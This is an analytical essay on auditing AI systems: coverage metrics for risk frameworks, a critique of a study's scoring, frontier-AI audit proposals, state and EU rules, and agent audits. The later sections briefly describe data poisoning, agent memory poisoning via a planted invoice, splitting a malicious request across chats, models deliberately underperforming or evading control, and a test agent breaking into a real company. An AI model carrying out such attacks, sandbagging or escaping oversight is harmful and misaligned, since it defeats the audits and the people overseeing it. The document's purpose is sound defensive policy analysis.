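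Giving each *finding* an owner until someone establishes the cause would probably work better. The bias reviewer, for example, would stay responsible for the triage gap and have the authority to demand the security log and the doctors' notes. This takes time from people who may have no expertise in what they are reading. An owner can also settle for the first plausible explanation, such as too few patients in the data, and everyone else will stop looking.

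Another option is to record a finding once and tag it with every category it concerns. This prevents double counting and would have put the hospital's clues in one place. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do something similar for risks. They give each risk a permanent identifier and mark its match with an outside framework as exact, close or narrow.

However, somebody has to keep the tags up to date. Eticas has already broadened and renamed its entry for leaked personal data, and it redirects the old identifier to the new one so that references in earlier audits still work. Tags can also mislead. That entry matches Article 15 of the AI Act only narrowly, but a reader who sees "Article 15" next to a test may think the test covers the whole article. And five people may read a finding with five tags without any of them being responsible for it.

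Auditors could also record causes separately from effects, as Slattery and colleagues do when they classify risks. A separate field for the cause would have shown that nobody had established why the triage model was missing these patients. Adding the field takes almost no extra work, though a busy reviewer might fill it with a guess.

Because categories can conflict, a change made for privacy should lead to new tests for bias and security. Waheed and colleagues looked at 11 existing software libraries for such tests and found none that covered all three areas, so they built their own. It covers six kinds of defence and eight risks, which makes 48 combinations before varying the model, the data or the strength of the defence. Auditors need to test some of that variation, because a test with only 67 poisoned records would have made private training appear to prevent backdoors.

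Retesting reveals a trade-off but doesn't resolve it. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* describes the choice of ε as a policy decision that technical work can only inform. The privacy reviewer will want a low value and the bias reviewer may want a higher one, so someone responsible for both privacy and bias has to decide.

Testing each group separately, as Suleymanov and colleagues recommend, also requires records of who belongs to which group. If the hospital had deleted the field showing who needed an interpreter, perhaps on the advice of its privacy reviewer, nobody could have measured the gap.

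## Measuring how much of the risk a framework covers

Overlapping categories can make a framework look more thorough than it is, because several headings may cover the same hazard. A simple check is to count how many hazards on a list drawn up by someone else the framework covers.

### Coverage as a fraction

The calculation is

coverage = hazards the framework deals with ÷ hazards on the reference list.

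"Deals with" can mean naming a hazard, requiring action on it or testing for it, so every framework has three coverage figures. Take an invented framework and a reference list of 24 hazards:

| What the framework does | Hazards | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | 18 | 75% |
| Requires action on it | 12 | 50% |
| Tests the system for it | 5 | 21% |

All three figures are correct. The framework's publisher will want to quote the 75%, but a customer deciding whether to rely on an audited system should care more about the 21%.

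The result also depends on how finely the list divides hazards. Suppose one of the 24 entries is "attacks on the model", and the framework gets credit for it by mentioning prompt injection. If that entry is split into seven kinds of attack, one of which is prompt injection, the list grows to 30 entries. The framework still covers 18 of them, so its coverage falls from 75% to 60% even though its text is unchanged.

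A coverage figure therefore means little unless it comes with the reference list, the degree of coverage and a rule for partial matches.

### How MIT built its list

The AI Risk Repository is the largest reference list. The version Slattery and colleagues described in March 2026 contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

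Slattery and colleagues began with 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, which let the researchers stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full, kept 43, and later added 31 that experts suggested. They excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector, so a hospital would need to add hazards specific to medicine to the list.

The researchers copied each risk word for word and then sorted the risks with two taxonomies. To build each taxonomy, they started from a published one, tried to sort the risks into it, changed it where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable.

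One causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each of the three has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. Frameworks attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and they place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it.

Only 2% of the risks involve a human acting intentionally before deployment, such as an outsider who poisons training data. Some entries on poisoning may be elsewhere, since Slattery and colleagues chose "other" for risks that arise both before and after deployment. A low share also doesn't prove neglect. They point out that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they didn't study.

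The other taxonomy classifies risks by what goes wrong. It started from a widely cited 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Attacks on AI systems were among the most common risks that didn't fit the 2022 taxonomy, so an auditor using it as a checklist would have had no obvious place to record data poisoning. The finished new taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

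| Domain | Frameworks naming it | Subdomains, with the share of frameworks naming each |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy 56%; attacks on AI systems and security weaknesses 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information 37%; loss of a shared sense of reality 16% |
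| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks and weapons 60%; disinformation and surveillance 51%; fraud and manipulation 37% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency 34%; relying on AI too much 33% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | Inequality and worse jobs 44%; concentration of power 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive pressure 21% |
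| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% |

### What the shares mean

Two thirds of the frameworks name something under "privacy and security", but only 34% name attacks on AI systems. A framework that mentions leaks of personal data but no attacks still counts as covering the whole domain. Many more frameworks name cyberattacks and weapons that people could develop with AI (60%) than name attacks on AI systems.

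The share that names data poisoning is probably even lower. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public page, includes weaknesses in development tools and hardware in the attacks subdomain, so a framework would get credit for covering it with just one entry about faulty chips.

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example when one agent's failure spreads to others. They appear in only 7% of the frameworks, and this gap matters more as companies deploy more agents.

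AI welfare concerns the possibility that some AI systems have experiences and that people could mistreat them. Only two documents mention it. Slattery and colleagues want frameworks to give it more attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience. But an audit that defines harm as damage to people, organisations or society excludes AI welfare by definition. Including AI welfare in the reference list lowers such a framework's coverage by about four percentage points, which reflects the audit's purpose more than the care taken in designing it.

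### Whether the best framework still misses 30%

In 2024 the repository's researchers reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks. The best one now, Gipiškis et al. (2024), misses 17%. It names 20 of the 24 subdomains and omits unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared sense of reality, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare.

The better result comes from documents that the researchers added later. The first 43 documents in their table appear to be those from the original release. The best of these, a 2024 work on the ethics of AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, still names 16 of the 24 subdomains and misses 33%.

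Newly added frameworks are not generally more complete. The median framework in the repository covers 8 of 24 subdomains, and the nine added in December 2025 cover an average of 7.9. A company that picks a framework without checking its coverage could easily choose one that omits two thirds of the subdomains.

Some documents score low because they are specialized. A 2025 document by Hammond and colleagues names only one of the 24 subdomains (4%) because it is entirely about multi-agent risks. Documents like this pull down the average, so the average of 8 of 24 probably understates what a framework written for general use covers.

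The level of detail makes a large difference here too:

| Framework | Domains named, of 7 | Subdomains named, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 7 (100%) | 10 (42%) |
| AIR 2024 | 5 (71%) | 11 (46%) |
| TC260's framework | 7 (100%) | 15 (63%) |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | 7 (100%) | 16 (67%) |

Slattery and colleagues list one framework only as "NIST (2024)", which is presumably the NIST profile. It covers every domain but includes fewer than half the subdomains, so its measured coverage depends on which level is counted. AIR 2024 also includes fewer than half the subdomains, even though it has 314 types of risk, so a long list of risks doesn't necessarily provide broad coverage.

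Some individual results look doubtful. NIST's profile gets no credit for covering attacks on AI systems, even though information security is one of its twelve areas. The likely reason is that the researchers assigned each risk only to its most relevant subdomain and may have put this one under cyberattacks. Counting both subdomains would raise the profile's coverage from 42% to 46%. Only one person coded each risk, though the team discussed some cases, and nobody has checked whether outsiders would code the risks the same way, so differences of one or two subdomains between frameworks mean very little.

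The list is also somewhat circular, because the researchers built it from the frameworks they then measured. Each subdomain is on the list because at least one framework includes it, so the 74 frameworks together cover 100% of the list. If the researchers found a new document with a 25th kind of risk, the best framework's coverage would fall from 83% to 80%.

All these figures count whether a framework names a risk, so one sentence about a risk earns the same credit as fifty criteria and a test. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. A company could write an entry for all 24 subdomains without testing anything, though the subdomains are good prompts for a planning meeting.

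### Eticas and NIST's twelve areas

Galdon Clavell and colleagues used a much shorter reference list, NIST's Generative AI Profile, to check the Eticas taxonomy. Their result of seven areas covered, four partly covered and one missing doesn't come with a percentage, which would depend on how much credit a partial match deserves:

- no credit: 7 ÷ 12, or 58%
- half credit: 9 ÷ 12, or 75%
- full credit: 11 ÷ 12, or 92%

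The direction of the comparison affects which gaps it reveals. If Eticas had started from its own categories and looked for matches in NIST's profile, it would have missed intellectual property.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues chose the profile because it is short, recent and authoritative, and because NIST didn't write it with Eticas in mind. Both lists group risks by what can go wrong, which makes them easier to match but also makes shared blind spots more likely. Eticas assessed its own taxonomy, so it had an interest in a good result.

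Galdon Clavell and colleagues report intellectual property as a gap, although part of that area, the exposure of confidential or proprietary information, fits under Eticas's entry on leaks of sensitive information. Eticas could have counted this as a fifth partial match and reported no missing areas, but they consider a reported gap more useful to readers than a weak match.

The check counts the risks a framework names, and the figure for risks it tests is much lower. Eticas's worked examples are on privacy and bias, which correspond to two of NIST's 12 areas, so its demonstrated testing reaches at most 17% of them. Even that overstates the coverage, since a few examples don't cover a whole area.

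Reversing the comparison gives a different result, with NIST's profile closely matching five of the eight categories Eticas has published (63%). Governance and transparency have weaker matches, and agentic AI has none. Each list contains something the other lacks, so neither is a complete inventory of AI risks.

### What crosswalks hide

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories or requirements of one framework to those of another. Crosswalks help companies avoid collecting the same evidence twice, but they are misleading when readers treat every match as coverage.

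Eticas's crosswalk compares its eight published categories with 18 frameworks. Each cell shows the best match among a category's subcategories. If a security category had ten subcategories and only the one on access control closely matched a standard, the cell would still show strong coverage. Someone who wanted to know whether the standard covers data poisoning would have to check the match for that particular risk.

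Matches can also be loose. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish ten matches for their entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups, none of them exact. One of the close matches is a control in ISO/IEC 42001 that calls for an impact assessment, which a company could carry out without calculating any selection rates. Another is the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe as much narrower than the Act's general rules on bias. They avoid the label "exact" because a harm and an activity are different things, but a crosswalk reduced to ticks no longer shows that the matches are inexact.

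A missing match may be an oversight. The crosswalk lists no match between Eticas's agentic AI category and the MIT repository, but the Eticas category includes failures that cascade through networks of agents, and the repository mentions cascading failures in its definition of multi-agent risks.

Subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in Slattery and colleagues' paper, but fraud and scams on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website. An auditor who cites only "MIT 4.2" could send a reader to the wrong risk.

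Dhiman objects more fundamentally to crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, because the three differ in legal force, in what they govern and in how they understand risk, and careful matching cannot remove those differences. ISO/IEC 42001 governs a company's management system, for example, while Article 10 of the Act concerns the data behind a particular AI system. A company-wide data policy might satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor without producing the evidence that Article 10 calls for. Dhiman also warns that a company could expose itself to liability by treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance.

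The frameworks can produce different verdicts on the same system. A bank that follows NIST's approach might measure the risk of its credit-scoring system in context and conclude that little remains, although the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Dhiman recommends recording both verdicts, since a favourable measurement doesn't cancel a legal duty. Averaging them would produce a figure that meets neither framework's requirements.

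Dhiman instead proposes eight shared governance domains, in which every control links to its sources and to the evidence for it. This would make it easier to see the basis for a match, though Dhiman hasn't yet tested the scheme in real organisations. The scheme also puts the three frameworks side by side in a row for robustness, accuracy and security. That row hides a large difference on data poisoning, because the Act requires countermeasures where appropriate while NIST's framework only mentions the problem. Replacing the ticks in a crosswalk with "named", "required" or "tested" would correct much of this omission and take very little space.

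### The study of 136 security concerns

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) looks for weaknesses in the wording of frameworks, without using a reference list of hazards. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers went line by line through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU expert group's ALTAI list, and the UK Information Commissioner's AI toolkit. They logged 136 "security concerns", places where following the text as written could weaken security, for example by exposing sensitive data.

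Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, with priority for the most serious. Each expert could confirm a concern, call it plausible or reject it, and at least three of the four had to agree before the researchers accepted it. Each expert spent about an hour on the review, so many of the 136 concerns have had no outside check.

The concerns themselves are useful because anyone revising these documents could work through the list and fix the wording. NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, ALTAI calls for state-of-the-art data protection without explaining what that involves, and the UK toolkit suggests mapping how data flow through a system but doesn't require it. The researchers' judgments also agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, where 1 is perfect.

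The study's percentages are much less useful, and readers should ignore them. According to its abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed". But the study defines this percentage as

(concerns rated high + concerns rated extremely high) ÷ all logged concerns.

This is the share of the logged concerns that the researchers considered serious. It contains no information about how many risks the framework addresses.

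The measure can also get worse when a framework gets better. The researchers logged 78 concerns about NIST's framework and rated 49 of them (63%) high or extremely high. Fixing ten of the less serious concerns would raise the figure to 72% (49 of 68), while adding twenty trivial flaws would lower it to 50% (49 of 98).

The published percentages don't follow from the study's own counts either:

| Framework | Logged concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share by these counts | Published share |
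|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

The researchers may have used a different cut-off for "high" when they calculated the percentages, but that wouldn't explain why the closing discussion gives a third figure for NIST, 56.41%. By the counts, the three frameworks are practically identical, and the UK toolkit no longer comes last.

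One of the study's tables also lists 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for NIST, the reverse of the figures in the rest of the study. The table is almost certainly wrong, because the NIST concerns that the study sorts by root cause add up to 78.

The study calculates each root cause's share of a framework's total risk score, then averages these shares. Because the shares always add up to 1, their average is 1 divided by the number of root causes, however serious the concerns are. The study interprets ALTAI's average of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the other two frameworks, as a weakness in ALTAI. But ALTAI's average is higher only because its concerns have three root causes and the others' have four.

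The "attack vector potential index" measures how concentrated a framework's concerns are in one root cause, although it is meant to measure exposure to attack. It multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk score and adds the results. ALTAI has the highest index, 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns are about poorly defined processes. A framework with a single minor flaw would get 1, the worst possible result.

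Raw counts of concerns aren't a fair way to compare frameworks either. The researchers attribute NIST's larger total to its broader coverage, and a framework with more advice gives critics more to object to. A framework that ignored security altogether might have very few concerns counted against it. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't account for concerns they had missed.

The study is still right in its general conclusion that complying with these documents doesn't make a system secure. The researchers recognise that ALTAI and the UK toolkit weren't written as security standards, and they warn organisations that use them that way. The vague wording they found is enough to support that warning without the scores.

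### Severity, test quality and missing hazards

Even a carefully calculated coverage figure treats all hazards as equally important. If somebody knew the probability and severity of each one, they could weight the calculation:

weighted coverage = sum of (probability × severity) for the hazards dealt with ÷ the same sum for all hazards on the list.

Suppose a list has three hazards, with expected losses of $80 million, $15 million and $5 million a year. A framework that deals only with the largest covers 33% of the hazards and 80% of the expected loss. A framework that deals with the other two covers 67% of the hazards and 20% of the expected loss. The ordinary calculation, which only counts hazards, wrongly ranks the second framework above the first.

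Nobody has reliable figures for the likelihood or severity of most entries on these lists. Slattery and colleagues recorded neither in the repository, but they would like researchers to assess both, as forecasters have done for some catastrophic risks. For rare disasters the weights would be little better than guesses, and because the possible losses are so large, those guesses would determine most of the result. Sorting hazards roughly into minor, serious and catastrophic groups and reporting coverage for each would probably work better. It would then be easy to spot a framework that named nearly all the minor hazards but none of the catastrophic ones.

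Coverage figures also give every test equal weight, regardless of quality. One auditor might look for a backdoor by sending a model 10,000 random prompts, with a 99% chance of missing a rare trigger. Another might scan the model's weights and every fine-tuning example. Both would add one hazard, data poisoning, to the "tested" count. Frameworks could at least report next to each tested hazard what the test would probably catch and what it would miss.

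Finally, coverage scores don't count hazards missing from the reference list. True coverage could therefore be lower than the published figure if the framework misses those hazards too, or higher if it addresses them. For example, Eticas gets no credit for its work on AI agents when scored against NIST's twelve areas. The MIT researchers review proposed additions to their list about twice a year, so a framework that named all 24 subdomains could still score 100% months after somebody discovered a new kind of attack.

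## Audits of frontier AI companies and AI agents

An auditor can work out beforehand whom a hiring tool might hurt and what to measure, because the tool has one purpose. This is harder for the most capable general-purpose models, since the same model might debug software, advise a patient and help someone plan a cyberattack. Its developer may also be using a stronger, unreleased version internally. Bias and privacy still matter for such models, but neither category covers whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether its developer could shut it down.

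In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and more than forty colleagues propose other categories for these companies. They count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to examine the whole company, using information it doesn't publish. Some of the group work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, which could gain business from such audits. The proposal is mainly for companies that keep their models' weights private, and only part of it applies to models anyone can download.

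### The four frontier categories

- Intentional misuse covers people who use a system to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or large-scale disinformation.
- Unintended system behaviour covers actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. It includes loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct a system.
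- Information security covers theft of model weights, research or customers' data, and sabotage of AI systems.
- Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise as people interact with AI and that don't fit neatly under misuse or unintended behaviour. Examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot and chatbots that facilitate self-harm.

In each category, the auditor verifies the company's claims and also judges its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Without the second task, a company that claimed very little would have an easy audit.

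Bias has no category of its own. If a general-purpose model marks down women's CVs, that is presumably unintended behaviour, but the category's name would not lead an auditor to calculate selection rates. Brundage and colleagues expect other auditors to examine how people use these models in particular sectors, such as hiring. Data poisoning fits better because sabotage comes under information security. However, its effects would look like unintended behaviour, so the auditors covering those two categories would still need to talk to each other.

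### How the researchers chose and checked them

The four categories cover risks where an auditor can link the harm directly to something the company did or failed to do. The auditor can then hold the company responsible and recommend a fix. For example, if thieves could easily copy a model's weights, the auditor can recommend that the company restrict who has access to them.

Brundage and colleagues checked the four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI. Every entry fitted a category, apart from two groups they set aside. One group involved AI that isn't frontier AI, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, which are very capable but only at driving. The other involved no very significant harm, as when a book on machine learning contained invented citations.

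Few framework writers have checked their categories against real incidents, so this check is a good start, but it was easy to pass. The "emergent social phenomena" category is partly for leftovers, which makes it hard to find an incident that fits no category. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many incidents the researchers set aside and how they decided which harms were significant.

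The database also has gaps, because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. It leaves out backdoors that nobody has triggered and any slow decline in people's ability to do their jobs without AI, which doesn't happen as a single incident.

The researchers also compared their categories with the policies of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and with three sets of rules:

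| Category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

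Rating information security as "fully included" in the two state laws seems generous. The laws require companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, but the researchers' category also includes customers' data and users' privacy.

### Structural risks

Structural risks come from the way AI changes the economy, institutions and incentives around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives three examples: people gradually losing skills because they let AI do their analytical work, economic transformation in general, and an economy so dependent on AI that a power cut does much more damage. These risks are deliberately left out of the four categories.

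The way the researchers chose the categories excludes structural risks. For example, if accountants across a country forgot how to check a balance sheet, no auditor could tell which company's model had caused it or what that company should have done instead. The researchers don't object to others auditing for structural risks, and they suggest that requiring companies to publish relevant information could help.

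But the boundary between hazards that are in and out of scope is not entirely clear. Emotional dependence on chatbots is in scope, even though, like loss of skill, it develops slowly and may involve several companies' products. A developer could study loss of skill in much the same way, by testing how well its long-term users write code without help. The difference may be that emotional dependence already has identifiable victims.

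Leaving out structural risks also makes frontier audits narrower than the many ordinary frameworks that name inequality and worse jobs as a risk.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers that share much of their wording. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe their approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

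A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
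- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "catastrophic". If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves on 60 different days, no single incident would have more than 50 victims. If criminals closely supervised a model while it attacked a hospital network, the attack probably wouldn't count either, because humans were overseeing it.

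SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to report how far they were involved before it releases a new model. It doesn't require an auditor to examine anything, and a company could arguably comply by stating that it used no third parties.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions and topics as California's SB 53. It is stricter in some respects, such as requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Like SB 53, it doesn't require audits.

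In July 2026, Illinois adopted a frontier AI law that requires an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028. The law follows California's and New York's in many respects, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of those states has an equivalent audit requirement.

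The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and to explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power to do the job.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, though there are some good safeguards. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

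A bigger weakness is that the company also writes most of the audit criteria, because the auditor checks whether it has followed its own framework. Suppose one company promises to pause a release if a model gives novices any useful help with a biological weapon, while another promises to pause only if the model can design the whole weapon. If each releases a model that gives novices some help, only the first company has broken its promise.

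The same section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section may have to find out whether the company's safety claims are true. The prohibition doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in another section.

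### The EU code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. According to the Commission's website, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

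These companies must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, privacy, economic security and concentration of power, so structural risks are not excluded. But each company decides whether its own model poses any of these as a systemic risk, so a company that would rather not assess one has some room to avoid it.

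According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk. The exceptions are when the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or when the company can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safety measures.

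Outside scrutiny of the company itself is weaker. The code calls for external assurance "as appropriate", and at least once a year the company itself assesses whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework.

| Rules | Status | What an outsider must examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary | The model, with two exceptions; the company only where appropriate |
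| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing |
| Illinois law | Audits from January 2028 | The company's compliance and internal controls |

The EU code and the Illinois law complement each other. An evaluator working under the code could find that a model is dangerous without learning that managers ignored earlier warnings. An auditor in Illinois could learn this by interviewing the managers, but might not test the model.

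Neither the EU code nor the three state laws cover data poisoning in much depth. The EU code mentions reviewing training data for signs of poisoning only as one example of how a company might gather information about risks. The state laws require companies to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. This arguably leaves out poisoned data, because it changes the weights through the company's own authorised training.

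### Four ways to audit the wrong thing

An auditor can choose sensible categories, test carefully and still mislead readers by examining the wrong part of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four versions of this abstraction error, as they call it, in which the auditor treats a correct conclusion about one part as a conclusion about the whole.

Companies have an incentive to submit their best-behaved system for audit, which is often the flagship product. They may also have research models, previews for business partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public gets. A favorable report on the flagship can be accurate but give customers no information about a special version with fewer safeguards.

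An audit can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because a system's behaviour depends on its operator's instructions, its filters, its tools and its memory. If an auditor tests a chatbot in March and the company lets it send emails in April, an attacker who hijacks the chatbot can then use it to email people. Some audits are wrong from the start because the company set up the system differently for the auditor than for the public.

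An audit can misjudge risk if it tests only single responses or the model alone. A model might refuse to write malicious software but answer five harmless-looking questions, in separate chats, whose answers together give someone everything they need to write it. It might also behave well in conversation but badly as part of an agent that uses many tools over several hours. An auditor who tests only the bare model could also overestimate the risk, because a model with dangerous abilities may do little harm behind strong controls.

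The last error is to examine the security of the public product but not that of the model weights and research code. A company may protect its public service with passwords, query limits and monitoring while leaving its weights or research code more exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

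To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. An auditor who knows how many chips a company has and what they are used for can notice a large training run that the company didn't disclose. The researchers also want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. In the chatbot example, the March finding would have expired when the company added email.

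### How much the auditor gets to see

Avoiding these errors takes time and access, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API; some internal documents | Yes |
| 2 (moderate) | Months or longer | Some model internals, logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | Expected in the first half of 2026 |
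| 3 (high) | Several years | The internals of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts at deception | Not yet |

The researchers recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and the researchers count this review among the first level 1 audits.

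Level 1 is a useful start, but it focuses on a single system, so it can't rule out most of the four errors. At level 2, auditors can repeat some of the company's own tests, compare its models with those it has deployed, and look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Even so, audits at the first two levels are much better at finding honest mistakes than fraud.

The level 2 improvement most relevant to data poisoning is access to parts of the training data. A random sample won't help much if one document in a million is poisoned. An auditor would do better to ask for all the fine-tuning data from a particular supplier.

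When the researchers surveyed outside testing in December 2025, most of it fell far short of this standard. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and companies often updated their systems without having them retested. The Illinois law doesn't specify a level of assurance, so the depth of an audit will depend largely on what auditors decide is "reasonably necessary" to see.

### Why most rules barely cover agents

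AI agents make it even easier to audit the wrong thing, because an agent's behaviour depends as much on its tools and permissions as on its model. A model that is harmless when it can only summarise invoices could be dangerous if it can also pay them.

Most binding rules barely cover AI agents, largely because of timing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that agents emerged as a way of deploying AI in roughly eighteen months, while laws and standards take years to negotiate. Of the 18 frameworks they compare, only five have a close match for their category on agents. The EU AI Act has a weaker match, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none.

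The older rules still apply to agents. An agent that screens job applicants is a hiring system under the AI Act, whatever its technical design. But rules written for simpler systems can be hard to apply to agents. Article 14, for example, requires human oversight. A recruiter can look through a ranking before rejecting anyone, but cannot review every step of an agent that reads files, sends emails and books interviews within seconds. An auditor could confirm that the employer has an oversight procedure without finding out whether anyone could intervene in time.

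The frontier rules are more up to date, although the crosswalk doesn't include them as separate frameworks. The EU code lists autonomous operation, tool use, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. But it applies only to the developers of the most advanced models, and most companies that deploy agents build on somebody else's. The state laws cover autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, but only above the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion.

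### What the frameworks for agents add

Three frameworks deal with agents directly. One is a top ten list of agent security risks from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. It includes tool misuse, unsafe code execution and memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers from one task to the next.

Older frameworks miss attacks such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and keeps notes on its suppliers. An attacker sends an invoice that gets the agent to record a new bank account for one supplier, and the agent pays the attacker for months. Auditors would not find this attack by inspecting the training data, because the attacker never touched it. They would need to read the agent's notes and check who can influence them.

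The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has adapted NIST's risk management framework to agents, which should suit companies that already use that framework. AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company, goes further by setting specific controls for agents that an auditor can check a company against. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited systems, which would give companies a financial reason to be audited even where no law requires it.

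Galdon Clavell and colleagues advise auditors to add one of these three when they audit an agent against the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001. That is sensible, but none is binding, so a company that would do badly can decline.

Audits of individual agents can miss failures that arise when agents from different companies interact. Suppose one firm's purchasing agent and another firm's sales agent react to each other's prices within seconds and drive the price of a part to ten times its usual level. Each agent may have passed its own audit, but no audit covered both. The Eticas taxonomy includes failures like this, but testing for them would require the firms to cooperate.

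### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Testing an agent can itself be dangerous. Suppose a developer tests its agent's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated company, but someone has mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The agent could find a real company with a similar name, ignore signs that the company is real, and break in.

An accident like this would combine unintended behaviour with poor security around the test, so it would fit the four frontier categories reasonably well. But an auditor who examined only the finished product would miss it, because the harm would happen before the developer sold anything.

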